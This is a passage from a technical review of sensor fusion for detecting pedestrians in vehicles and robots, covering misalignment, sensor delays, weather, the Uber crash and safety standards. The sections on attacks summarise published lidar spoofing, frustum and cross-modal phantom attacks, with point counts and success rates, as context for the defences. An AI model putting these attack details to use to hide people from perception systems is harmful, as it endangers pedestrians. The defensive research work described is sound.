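Camera-lidar networks usually depend more on the lidar. *MambaFusion* (2026) trained a network with one sensor's features randomly removed 15% of the time. The network kept 85.2% of its mAP without the camera and 67.3% without the lidar. These figures are averages over all object classes, so they don't show whether the network still detects pedestrians often enough for a vehicle to stop for them, though *MambaFusion* describes the result as preserving essential safety margins.

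A clean camera can also compensate for a partly blocked lidar. *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (2025) simulated increasing blockage of the lidar while leaving the images intact. The fused network's mAP, again averaged over all classes, fell from 68.52 to 50.09, a more gradual decline than with the lidar alone. These figures are hard to compare with the KAIST results, which are log-average miss rates.

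### Two images that do not line up

With both sensors working, the network still has to combine data about the same person. As in a stereo camera, a visible and a thermal camera mounted side by side record a person at different positions in their images, an effect called parallax. Software can shift one image to match the other, but a fixed shift is correct at only one distance. For cameras *B* metres apart with a focal length of *f* pixels, the remaining offset is

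offset = *f* × *B* × |1/*Z* − 1/*Z*₀|

where *Z* is the person's distance and *Z*₀ is the distance for which the images line up. Take a focal length of 600 pixels and cameras 10 cm apart, aligned for 10 m. A person 2 m away has an offset of 600 × 0.1 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 24 pixels. At that distance, a body 50 cm wide covers 150 pixels, so the offset is 16% of its width.

If the cameras take their images at different times, any movement in between adds to the offset. Suppose the thermal image is 100 milliseconds older than the visible one. Someone walking across the robot's path at 1.5 m per second moves 15 cm in that time. If the robot turns at 45° per second, everything in the image shifts by about 47 pixels, regardless of distance.

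A camera with a rolling shutter adds a smaller offset because it records the image row by row. In Zoox's self-driving test cars, each row starts 25 microseconds after the one above. In a 1,000-row image, the last row therefore starts about 25 ms after the first. A thermal camera that captures its whole image at once can exactly match the timing of only some of those rows.

| Cause | Offset at 2 m | Offset at 10 m |
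|---|---|---|
| Parallax, images aligned for 10 m | 24 pixels (16% of body width) | 0 |
| Parallax, images aligned for 2 m | 0 | 24 pixels (80%) |
| Person walks across, 100 ms delay | 45 pixels (30%) | 9 pixels (30%) |
| Robot turns, 100 ms delay | 47 pixels (31%) | 47 pixels (157%) |
| Robot turns, rolling shutter, last row | 12 pixels (8%) | 12 pixels (39%) |

If two equal boxes are offset sideways by a share *s* of their width, their intersection over union is (1 − *s*) / (1 + *s*). This is 0.72 at an offset of 16%, 0.53 at 31%, and only 0.11 at 80%. When the offset exceeds 100%, the person's warm outline lies entirely beside the visible one. The network then combines the visible person with a cold background, which resembles the pairs in ROTX-MP.

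For a robot that mainly needs to detect people within a few metres, parallax is less of a problem than turning. In this example, aligning the images for a long distance limits the parallax error for nearby people to a fifth of their body width. Correcting the offset from turning requires either accurate timing or software that uses both capture times to compensate for the rotation.

#### How much misalignment costs

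*Strip-Fusion* tests a network that processes the visible and thermal images separately, exchanges features between them at several scales, and then predicts one set of boxes for each. The network's best miss rate was 7.44 on KAIST, where the visible and thermal images line up well, and 16.34 on CVC-14, where many pairs don't.

Misalignment may explain only part of this difference, because CVC-14 uses greyscale images and different cameras. The visible-only detector also had a higher miss rate there, 38.31 compared with 22.25 on KAIST. Fusion still helped a great deal on both datasets, reducing the visible-only miss rate by about 67% on KAIST and 57% on CVC-14. The smaller reduction on CVC-14 is consistent with misalignment making fusion somewhat less effective.

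The thermal-only detector's miss rate of 80.77% on CVC-14 may overstate the thermal camera's weakness. Kanu-Asiegbu and colleagues followed the usual practice of scoring against boxes drawn on the visible images, so a detector that correctly marks a person where the thermal image shows them can count as having missed them. Such a detection would still be useful to a robot.

Using five consecutive image pairs instead of one lowered the miss rate on CVC-14 from 18.02 to 16.34 but raised it on KAIST from 7.44 to 9.70. Kanu-Asiegbu and colleagues suggest that people and the car move too much over longer sequences for their method, which takes features from earlier images at the person's current position.

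Their software also includes an optional final step that merges each overlapping pair of visible and thermal boxes and averages the two scores. This step reduces false alarms by removing boxes that have no partner. It is nearly the opposite of the either-channel rule, and it could remove a correct detection when the two images are far enough apart. In one CVC-14 example, it also failed to remove false detections with high confidence scores.

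Camera-lidar networks differ widely in how well they tolerate errors in the sensors' relative positions. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022), such errors lowered TransFusion's score by less than one percentage point on average. TransFusion learns which part of the image belongs to which object, so it probably needs less exact alignment between the sensors. *Benchmarking Robustness of AI-Enabled Multi-sensor Fusion Systems* (2023) found that these errors had a significant effect overall, with larger losses in three detectors than in systems for tracking or for filling in depth images.

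### Data that arrive a tenth of a second late

Even when two sensors record at the same moment, a busy processor or network can delay the data from one of them. If the camera data is late, the fusion software combines a current lidar scan with an old image. *Robust sensor fusion against on-vehicle sensor staleness* (Fan, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) reports one-frame delays of this kind in a 30-minute recording from a Zoox car in a busy place. The lidars and cameras run at 10 frames per second, so one frame is 100 ms.

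They tested the effect on a mid-fusion network that combines cameras, lidars and radars. The table shows its results for pedestrians.

| Situation | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| All sensors up to date | 37.6% | 22.6% |
| Camera images 100 ms late | 5.7% | 7.1% |
| Camera input switched off | 37.5% | 25.2% |
| Images 100 ms late, after training with some late data | 34.4% | 22.0% |

The late images made the network miss most of the pedestrians it would otherwise have found, but removing the images altogether had no such effect. With all sensors up to date, the camera added almost nothing to pedestrian recall, so using it introduced the risk of late images for very little benefit. Recall for cars fell less, from 74.5% to 45.6%. Fan and colleagues conclude that smaller objects are more vulnerable to misalignment.

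The network was given the time difference between the image and every lidar and radar point, but this didn't help until the training data included late images, because doing well in training had not depended on it before. Late data amounting to 1.25% of the normal training data was enough to restore most of the performance. Much larger amounts made the results worse, even when all sensors were up to date.

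Fan and colleagues recommend using late data up to a limit, for example 150 ms, and ignoring the sensor beyond that. But they note that switching off the lidar harms the network much more than switching off the camera, so ignoring a late sensor works less well when that sensor is the lidar. The absolute recall figures are low and the data are private, so it is hard to say what the figures would mean for people a few metres from a robot, but this doesn't affect the comparison between a late camera and no camera.

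#### Late lidar scans

The 88.5% fall in mAP mentioned earlier comes from *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*, by Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues. They studied deliberate delays, but an overloaded computer could cause the same delays. The 88.5% fall is for cars and for one network, MVXNet. The table shows average precision for pedestrians with a delay of one frame.

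| Data | MVXNet, KITTI | BEVFusion, nuScenes |
|---|---|---|
| Both sensors up to date | 87.6 | 88.1 |
| Camera late | 87.6 | 85.0 |
| Lidar late | 34.2 | 57.2 |
| Both late | 34.2 | 25.6 |

In the last row, both sensors are equally late, so their data agree with each other. MVXNet scored exactly the same in that case as with a late lidar alone, so disagreement between the sensors can't be the main cause of the losses. This supports the earlier suggestion that much of the loss comes from boxes at people's old positions. For BEVFusion, an up-to-date camera recovered part of the loss, which counts in favour of fusion.

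The figures mean something different for a slow robot, which moves less during the same delay. A car at 10 m per second moves 1 m in 100 ms, enough to put a pedestrian's box entirely in the wrong place. A robot at 1 m per second moves 10 cm, and a box that far off would usually still count as a hit. But a turning robot would misplace distant people by much more.

BEVFusion's pedestrian score on nuScenes with late lidar is the same for every delay from one to five frames, which is odd because an older scan should lower the score more. On KITTI, MVXNet's score fell steadily, from 34.2 with a one-frame delay to 20.2 with a five-frame delay. The nuScenes result is therefore better evidence that delay matters than of how much it matters.

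Shahriar and colleagues also show an example in which MVXNet does not detect a pedestrian who appears in a delayed camera image but not in the current lidar scan. The network was probably right to leave the pedestrian out, since the person had likely left the view by the time of the scan. In a more serious example, old lidar scans repeatedly replaced new ones in a driving simulator, and the simulated car failed to detect an oncoming truck and hit it. In another run, the car braked for a vehicle that had already passed.

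These results don't establish that a late lidar is always worse than a late camera. A late camera was disastrous for the Zoox network, perhaps because that network makes its predictions relative to the time of the image. Results for tracking conflict. The 2023 benchmark found that delaying the lidar by 0.3 seconds reduced the robustness score of two trackers by nearly 60%, while delaying the camera by the same amount reduced it by 10% to 20%. A late lidar hardly affected the tracker that Shahriar and colleagues tested, but a camera delay of three frames cut its accuracy for cars by 73%. Engineers would have to delay each sensor in turn on their own network to find out which delay matters.

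A sensor can also keep sending the same frame. In the 2022 benchmark, detection performance fell roughly in proportion to the share of stuck frames. TransFusion lost little performance when the camera got stuck, but it lost more than the other fusion networks when the lidar did.

### Weather that reaches several sensors

Rain, snow and fog can make both a camera and a lidar fail, but they rarely affect the two equally. *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog* (2019) introduced a dataset of driving in bad weather, with 100,000 labels and recordings from a camera, lidar, radar, thermal camera and gated near-infrared camera. It describes the failures as asymmetric, which is a problem for the many networks that combine sensor data in a fixed way.

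*SAMFusion* (Palladin, Dietze and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest gain in detecting people, using a network that combines a colour camera, a lidar, a radar and a gated camera. A gated camera sends out a flash of near-infrared light and opens its shutter only when light from a chosen range of distances returns, which excludes much of the light that nearby fog scatters back. The network also uses distance information to determine how to combine the sensors' data. For distant pedestrians in fog, its average precision was 17.2 points higher than the next best method's.

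So fusion can help most in the conditions where a single camera or lidar is weakest. But the 17.2 points are an advantage over another method, and they reflect both the additional sensors and a better way of combining them. Distant pedestrians in fog are also unusual for an indoor robot, which is more likely to encounter steam from a cleaning machine or mist at the door of a cold store.

#### Bad data are not the same as missing data

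*Repair Before You Fuse* (2026) tested camera-lidar networks on KITTI-C, a version of the KITTI recordings with simulated weather and sensor faults. In one example of each condition, a fused network found 1 of 15 cars in snow, 5 of 19 in rain and 4 of 10 in fog. The paper's method repairs the camera and lidar inputs before the network combines them. With repaired inputs, the same detector found 8 of the cars in snow, 16 in rain and all 10 in fog, without additional false detections in these examples.

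Repairing only the camera input raised one network's average precision by 20.09 points in snow, 19.71 in rain and 16.17 in fog. The lidar data were unchanged, so the network evidently already had enough information to do much better, but the corrupted images interfered. Late images had a similar effect in the Zoox network, which performed worse with a faulty camera than with no camera.

Averaged across all the simulated faults, repairing both inputs gave this network a much smaller gain of 3.36 points. In fog, repairing both did slightly worse than repairing the camera alone. The examples are counts of cars, so they are weak evidence of how many people the network would find.

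Testing faults one at a time can also hide their combined effect. *MSC-Bench* (2025) defines 16 types of corruption for driving networks, including combinations such as a failed camera and lidar interference. Such tests are more informative about faults that share a cause than tests in which one sensor always stays clean. But simulated combinations don't measure how often the faults occur together on a real vehicle.

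Fusion commonly fails, even in good weather, when obstacles hide a person from both cameras. On heavily hidden pedestrians in KAIST, *Strip-Fusion* reports a miss rate of 63.58% for the visible-only detector and 66.12% for the thermal-only detector. Fusion lowered the miss rate to 41.05% at best, so it still missed about two in five of these pedestrians.

### A fatal collision and tests with reflective clothing

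Failures on the road can also begin outside the sensors and the fusion network. On 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's self-driving division killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road. The car had cameras, radars and a lidar. The US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report on the collision lets readers separate what the sensors recorded from what the software did with it.

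The radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, and the lidar 5.2 seconds before. The car was travelling at about 44 mph, or 20 m per second, so it was still more than 100 m away. With firm braking, a car at that speed can stop in roughly 30 m on a dry road, so both sensors detected her early enough for the car to stop.

The software labelled the woman crossing the road as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle at different times, but never as a pedestrian. Its design did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded its record of her earlier movement and treated her as a new object. It therefore repeatedly failed to predict that she would walk into the car's path.

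**Braking.** The software determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second pause before any emergency response, to avoid reacting to false alarms, so the car began to slow down only 0.2 seconds before it hit the pedestrian. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while the test system was driving. The safety driver was looking at a phone, and the Board named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

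Accepting a "person" label from either channel would not have helped, because no channel had produced one. A simpler rule that brakes for any solid object in or approaching the car's path might have helped, since the object had been in the data for more than five seconds. This is a reason to test robots that work near people all the way from sensor to brakes, including when the detector gets the class wrong.

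The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research organisation funded by insurers, tested the complete chain in ordinary cars. In tests published in 2025, three 2023 models approached a pedestrian dummy in the dark at 25 mph. The researchers varied the street lighting and the dummy's clothing, some of which had reflective material. The Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of its runs and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%, while the Subaru Forester hit it only once.

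The institute found that reflective strips, like those on road workers' clothing, could keep the Honda and the Mazda from braking, so clothing meant to make a person more visible to drivers can't be assumed to help an automatic system. The two overall percentages don't measure this effect, because they also include runs with ordinary clothes.

The Honda and the Mazda combine a camera with a radar, while the Subaru relies on a pair of cameras for this task. The tests don't show that fusion caused the collisions, because the institute tested whole cars and did not compare the same car with one sensor switched off. The bright strips may have confused the camera's detector, and the braking software may then have ignored a correct radar signal because the camera had not confirmed a pedestrian. The radar may also have received too weak an echo from the dummy. Only recordings of each sensor's own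 detections could distinguish between these explanations.

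## Defences and designs that keep sensors separate

In the Uber collision, two sensors recorded the pedestrian in time, but the car still hit her. An added sensor protects people only if its data can stop the machine when another sensor, or the software, is wrong. Researchers have tried to ensure this by checking whether sensors agree and by proving limits on what an attacker can achieve. Engineers can also give each sensor its own path to the brakes, with or without a network that recognises people.

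### Checks for data that don't fit together

Early attacks on lidar mostly created objects that weren't there, so most of the published checks look for false objects and delete them. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes four of these checks.

| Check | What it examines | What it treats as suspicious |
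|---|---|---|
| CARLO | Lidar points around a detected object | Many points that seem to have passed through the object |
| ShadowCatcher | The empty "shadow" behind the object | A shadow unlike that of a solid object |
| SVF | Each lidar point, as viewed from the sensor | Points that don't fit that view |
| LIFE | Camera and lidar detections, and the raw data | Results that don't match between the two sensors |

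Only LIFE compares two sensors. The other three test whether the lidar data make physical sense.

When the lidar detector reports a person, CARLO finds every laser direction that passes through the reported box and calculates what share of the returns in those directions come from behind it. If the share is too high, CARLO deletes the detection, because a solid body would have blocked the light.

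The 16-beam lidar from the earlier example sends about 290 pulses towards a person 5 m away. If the limit is 20% and 15% of the pulses pass by a real person's arms and legs, the software keeps the detection. An attacker who injects 200 false points leaves 90 pulses, or 31%, that reach the wall behind, so the software deletes the false person. At 10 m, only 56 pulses cross the same area, so the attacker can replace them all and the false person passes the check.

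Hallyburton and colleagues found the same weakness in simulated attacks with false cars. At 30 m, the attacks fooled lidar detectors about as often with CARLO as without it.

The reverse attack is more worrying for a robot near people. An attacker can inject points behind a real object so that light seems to have passed through it, and the check then deletes a correct detection. With up to 200 randomly placed points, this attack worked on more than 40% of vehicles at 50 m. A check that can only delete detections cannot find a person the detector missed, and it gives an attacker another way to hide someone.

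#### False points that match the camera image

Fusing camera and lidar data provides a check on whether the sensors agree, since false lidar points usually have no matching object in the image. In one test of four camera-lidar networks, simple injection attacks generally succeeded less than 5% of the time against three of them. The exception was EPNet, but nearly 40% of its detections were false even without an attack.

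The frustum attack gets around this. A single camera measures an object's direction but not its distance, so the object could be anywhere in a pyramid-shaped region, or frustum, that widens away from the lens. False points inside a real object's frustum therefore appear consistent with the camera image. In one example, a car 25 m away had 238 genuine lidar points, but 20 false points further back made a fused network report the car at the wrong distance.

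If the same happened with a person 2 m from a robot, and the network placed them at 9 m, both sensors would support the detection but the robot would keep driving.

Hallyburton and colleagues simulated over 75 million such attacks on cars in the KITTI driving recordings, against seven networks. At 35 m, they could hide about half the cars from every network except EPNet. This overstates what a real attacker would achieve, because a car counted as vulnerable if any tested combination of point count and distance worked. They also injected points with real equipment, but did not fully demonstrate the attack with both the attacker and the target moving. Their lidar was a VLP-16, the only one of nine models on which Sato and colleagues could later inject a chosen shape.

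Duke University's *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion for Autonomous Vehicles*, the project's own summary, reports that the attack got past CARLO, SVF and ShadowCatcher. It suggests the same result for LIFE, but the researchers only discussed that defence and did not run it. LIFE's original tests used a stereo camera, which measures distance on its own. Comparing the camera's distances with the lidar's should catch a case where one sensor places a person at 2 m and the other at 9 m.

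#### A false object in both sensors

*Cross-Modal Phantom* (Khan and Hasan, 2026) simulated an attack that gives the camera and the lidar the same false object. Khan and Hasan pasted a picture of a car or pedestrian into 400 KITTI scenes and added matching lidar points at the same place, 20 to 40 m ahead. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector reported the false object in 85.5% of scenes overall and in 83.0% of those with a pedestrian.

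The study's design weakens the result as evidence against fusion. The final detector was PointPillars, which was designed for lidar data alone, and the study included no comparison using only the false lidar points. The added objects came from real KITTI scenes, so a good detector should find them. Khan and Hasan also did not build the projector and lidar equipment that a real attack would need, or test any agreement check as a defence.

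Still, a check for disagreement can't reveal an attack that makes the sensors agree. A false pedestrian would stop a robot, which is a nuisance but usually not a danger to people. It is more serious when both detectors miss a real person, as with the visible-thermal clothing.

Agreement checks are therefore most useful if the robot slows down or stops when its sensors disagree. If the software instead deletes the unconfirmed detection, the robot is no better at finding people than its worse sensor.

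### Guarantees against any attack within a limit

A certified defence mathematically guarantees that no attack within a stated limit can change the result, even if the attacker knows everything about the network. A check without this guarantee may work only until someone designs a better attack.

#### Voting on small samples of the data

In *MMCert*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) present what they call the first such defence for networks with several kinds of input. The system draws a small random sample of pixels from a colour image and another from a depth image, then runs the network on only those pixels. It repeats this process 100 times and takes the most common answer.

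An attacker who has changed only a few pixels can't affect most of the votes, because most samples don't contain any of the changed pixels. Let *M* be the original pair of images and *G*(*M*) the answer that wins the vote. The guarantee is

*G*(*M*′) = *G*(*M*) for every *M*′ with at most *r*₁ changed colour pixels and *r*₂ changed depth pixels

It holds, apart from tiny rounding terms, if

*a* − *b* ≥ 2 × (1 − *q*)

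where *a* is a cautious estimate of the winning answer's share of the votes, *b* is the same for the runner-up, and *q* is the probability that a sample contains no changed pixels. At most a share of 1 − *q* of the votes can change. The factor of 2 is there because each changed vote can take one from the winner and give one to the runner-up.

If the system draws *k*₁ of *n*₁ colour pixels and *k*₂ of *n*₂ depth pixels, then

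*q* ≈ (1 − *k*₁/*n*₁)^*r*₁ × (1 − *k*₂/*n*₂)^*r*₂

In one experiment, each image had 465,750 pixels, and each sample contained 9,000 colour pixels and 1,000 depth pixels. Even with a unanimous vote and no sampling error, *q* has to be at least 0.5, so the limit was about 30 changed pixels in each image, or less than 0.01% of the total.

A printed shirt changes far more pixels than the guarantee allows. At a focal length of 600 pixels, the front of a shirt 50 cm wide and 60 cm long fills about 4,300 pixels at a distance of 5 m. The guarantee therefore does not apply to the shirt, or to clothing with a thermal pattern of similar size.

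Attacks that change only the depth data come closer to the limit, which is about 320 changed pixels by the same calculation. Many lidar attacks use only 200 false points, but software often fills the gaps between lidar points to make a depth image, so one false point can change many pixels. Wang and colleagues also found it better to draw fewer pixels from the channel that an attacker can change more easily, as long as ordinary results stay accurate enough.

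The experiments covered road segmentation, which marks the drivable area in an image, and the recognition of emotions from video and sound, but not person detection. In the emotion test, the system could guarantee a correct answer for more than 40% of recordings when an attacker changed 8 video frames and 8 audio frames, but for none when the attacker changed 10 of each. To use this defence, a robot that processes 10 images per second would have to run its network 1,000 times per second.

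#### Guarantees for a car that turns or moves

*COMMIT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) certifies that a detector keeps finding the car ahead when that car turns by up to 30° either way, or stands anywhere between 10 and 15 m away. It adds random noise to the camera and lidar data many times and takes the median result, which changes only slowly when the input changes. It tests closely spaced positions and calculates how far the result could drop at the positions in between.

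The table shows the percentage of 62 simulated scenes with a guarantee over the full range of movement. "Detected" means a confidence score above 0.8, and "located" means a box that overlaps the true one by more than 50%.

| Network | Sensors | Turning: detected | Turning: located | Distance: detected | Distance: located |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | Camera | 75.81 | 0 | 27.42 | 0 |
| SECOND | Lidar | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
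| CLOCs | Both | 50.00 | 53.23 | 61.29 | 48.39 |
| FocalsConv | Both | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that fused networks are more robust than single-sensor ones, but this depends on the network and the measure. FocalsConv had the best result for detecting a turning car, but its guarantee was zero when the distance varied. The camera-only network detected a turning car better than CLOCs did. Some of the zeros reflect real failures. Even without added noise, the lidar network's confidence fell below 0.8 at some angle in all but one of the 62 scenes, and at some distance in every scene. Other zeros mean only that the method could not prove a guarantee. For example, the lidar network located the car at every tested distance in 80.65% of scenes.

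These guarantees don't cover patches, clothing or false lidar points. They come close to covering a natural shift, since a person near a robot also turns and moves, but they leave out bending and arm swings. Certifying a turning car took 600 small steps with 1,000 noisy copies each, or 600,000 runs per scene. Certifying turning and distance together, with the distance test's 500 steps, would take 300 million runs, and each further type of movement would multiply that number again. The result also depends on an assumption about what happens within each small step, which was checked by experiment but not proved.

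The existing proofs cover either very small changes to the data or simple movements of a rigid object. They do not cover the physical attacks that hide people.

### The price of accepting any detection

Under the either-channel rule, hiding a person requires deceiving both detectors. This holds without any proof about the networks themselves, provided that no software between the detectors and the brakes can discard a detection because the other channel lacks it. The drawback is that a false alarm from either channel also stops the robot.

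Suppose a robot has up to three channels, each processing 10 frames per second, or 36,000 per hour. Each channel misses a person in 1% of frames and falsely reports a person in 1 of every 10,000. For simplicity, all errors are independent. The third column assumes an attack makes one channel miss the person in every frame.

| The robot stops if a person is reported by | Frames missed, no attack | Frames missed, one channel deceived | False stops |
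|---|---|---|---|
| Its only channel | 1% | 100% | 3.6 per hour |
| Either of two | 0.01% | 1% | 7.2 per hour |
| Any of three | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 10.8 per hour |
| Both of two | 1.99% | 100% | 1 in about 2,800 hours |
| At least two of three | 0.03% | 1.99% | 1 in about 930 hours |

If any one channel can stop the robot and the channels miss people independently, the probability that all of them miss a person is the product of their individual miss probabilities, but their false alarms add up. If the robot needs 20 seconds to restart after each false alarm, it loses 3.6 minutes per hour with three channels, compared with 1.2 minutes with one.

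A majority vote among three channels nearly eliminates false stops and still works when one channel fails to detect a person. It would fail if clothing hid the wearer from both the visible and thermal detectors, because those two would outvote the third even if it were unaffected. If any single channel can stop the robot, the robot misses the wearer in only 1% of frames.

Real errors aren't independent. Shared misses raise the joint miss rate, but shared false alarms, such as a mannequin mistaken for a person in both the visible and depth channels, cause fewer stops than independent errors would.

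Requiring two consecutive detections within a channel would remove nearly all random false alarms, but would add a delay of 0.1 seconds, or 10 cm of travel at 1 m per second. It would not remove false alarms from a coat on a hook, which can recur in every frame. Raising each channel's threshold also reduces false stops, but loses some of the detections that engineers added the sensor to provide. Uber's one-second pause before braking shows that simple ways of suppressing false alarms can be dangerous.

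Slowing down is often a better first response than stopping. If only one channel detects a person, the robot could slow enough to stop within a few centimetres and keep that speed until the detection disappears or the robot gets too close. A false alarm then delays the robot by a few seconds, and a real person is still protected as long as one channel keeps detecting them.

### Stopping for anything inside a zone

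A ranging sensor can protect people without recognising them and without a trained network. Engineers define a zone around the machine and store the distance to the zone's edge in each direction the sensor measures. If enough neighbouring measurements are shorter than the stored distances, the machine stops.

Printed patterns lose their main effect on a zone monitor because it has no classifier to mislead. A pattern on a shirt doesn't change the fact that its wearer is 1.5 m away, and the rule applies without identifying the object as a person. The solid shapes with which Cao and colleagues fooled a camera and a lidar together would also have triggered a stop, because the lidar still received points from them. So would the car in the frustum example, since most of its 238 genuine points remained in place.

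The zone has to be long enough for the robot to stop in time. A cautious estimate also counts a person who walks towards the robot at 1.6 m per second, a speed commonly used in machine safety:

length = *v* × *t* + *v*² / (2*a*) + 1.6 × (*t* + *v*/*a*) + margin

where *v* is the robot's speed, *t* the time before it starts to brake and *a* its deceleration. The table assumes 0.3 seconds, 1 m per second squared and a margin of 10 cm for measurement error.

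| Robot's speed | Length of the zone |
|---|---|
| 0.3 m per second | 1.2 m |
| 1 m per second | 3.0 m |
| 2 m per second | 6.4 m |

#### What it costs to give up recognition

A zone monitor stops the robot for a pallet, a swinging door or loose packaging film just as it does for a person. A faster robot needs a longer zone, which will more often contain something harmless. In a narrow or crowded aisle, the robot may have to drive slowly all day.

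The problem is worst when a robot has to approach an object. A robot that lifts pallets must drive up to them, so its software has to shrink the protective zone or switch part of it off for the last metre. Anyone who steps between the robot and the pallet at that moment loses the protection. A learned classifier could identify the pallet and keep the zone active for everything else, but an attacker could then defeat the protection by making the classifier mistake a person for a pallet.

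Dark or mirror-like surfaces, dust on the window and limited resolution also still limit what the sensor can detect. The beams of the 16-beam lidar are about 10 cm apart at 3 m, so a horizontal arm 8 cm thick can fit between them. Steam and airborne dust can cause false stops, and a filter that ignores small groups of points to prevent this may also ignore a hand.

An attack that removes lidar points defeats a simple zone monitor, because no measurement is then shorter than the stored distance. To prevent this, the robot can treat missing data as a reason to stop. For example, a sensor tilted towards the floor should always measure the floor at a known distance, and the robot can stop if that measurement disappears. It would then also stop for some people in very dark clothes, whose bodies block the floor even if they return no usable light. However, it would make more false stops at wet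 or shiny patches of floor.

#### Devices with a safety rating

Mobile robots have long used safety laser scanners, which monitor a flat zone near the floor. Newer devices, such as SICK's safeVisionary2, monitor a volume. The safeVisionary2 is a time-of-flight camera rated at performance level c. The levels run from a to e, and c allows roughly one to three dangerous failures per million hours of operation. That rate covers only faults in the device when it is used as its maker specifies, so it doesn't count people the device misses for other reasons, such as a jacket that reflects too little light.

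A learned person detector can still work alongside a zone monitor, as long as it can trigger a stop but never cancel one. It could make the robot slow down for a person 8 m away, well before they reach the zone, or plan a wider path around them. If the person's clothing causes the detector to miss them, the robot loses this early response, but the zone monitor still stops it.

### What the safety specification requires of combined sensors

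TS 62998-1 is an International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) specification for sensors that protect people from machines. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2019) explains why the specification was needed. An older series of standards covers particular technologies, typical indoor conditions and the detection of adults' body parts by their shape and reflectivity. General safety standards cover almost any design but give too little guidance to prevent a sensor from failing to detect an object in certain conditions. Mobile robots increasingly use sensors that neither adequately covers, including combinations of technologies and sensors that classify objects.

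The specification covers systems that detect people entering a hazardous area and systems that distinguish them from other objects, so it doesn't prohibit recognition. It also defines a safety-related zone, where the sensor must detect the specified objects, and an automation-related zone, where detections are used for the machine's ordinary work. A robot could use a learned detector in the automation-related zone and a simple distance rule in the safety-related zone.

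When an integrator combines several safety-related sensors into one system, the specification treats the result as something new to assess. The integrator has to establish, for the combined system:

- the limits of use
- the detection capability and the sensing zones
- the dependability under environmental conditions
- the safety-related information that the system passes on
- the performance class and the response time
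- the verification and validation.

The performance class of two combined sensors is capped, so a manufacturer can't multiply their failure rates and claim whatever safety level results. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2023), Part 3 of the series, adds guidance on the physical properties and materials of the objects that a sensor must detect, and on interference from other objects nearby. Both matter for common-cause failures, since a metallised suit or a cloud of steam can affect several sensors.

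Deliberate deception may soon receive more attention. IEC's *Varnost strojev* (2026), a draft listed under the Slovenian for "Safety of machinery", would replace the specification with a full international standard and add requirements for controlling hazards caused by security vulnerabilities. National committees had until 1 May 2026 to vote on the draft, which may still change.
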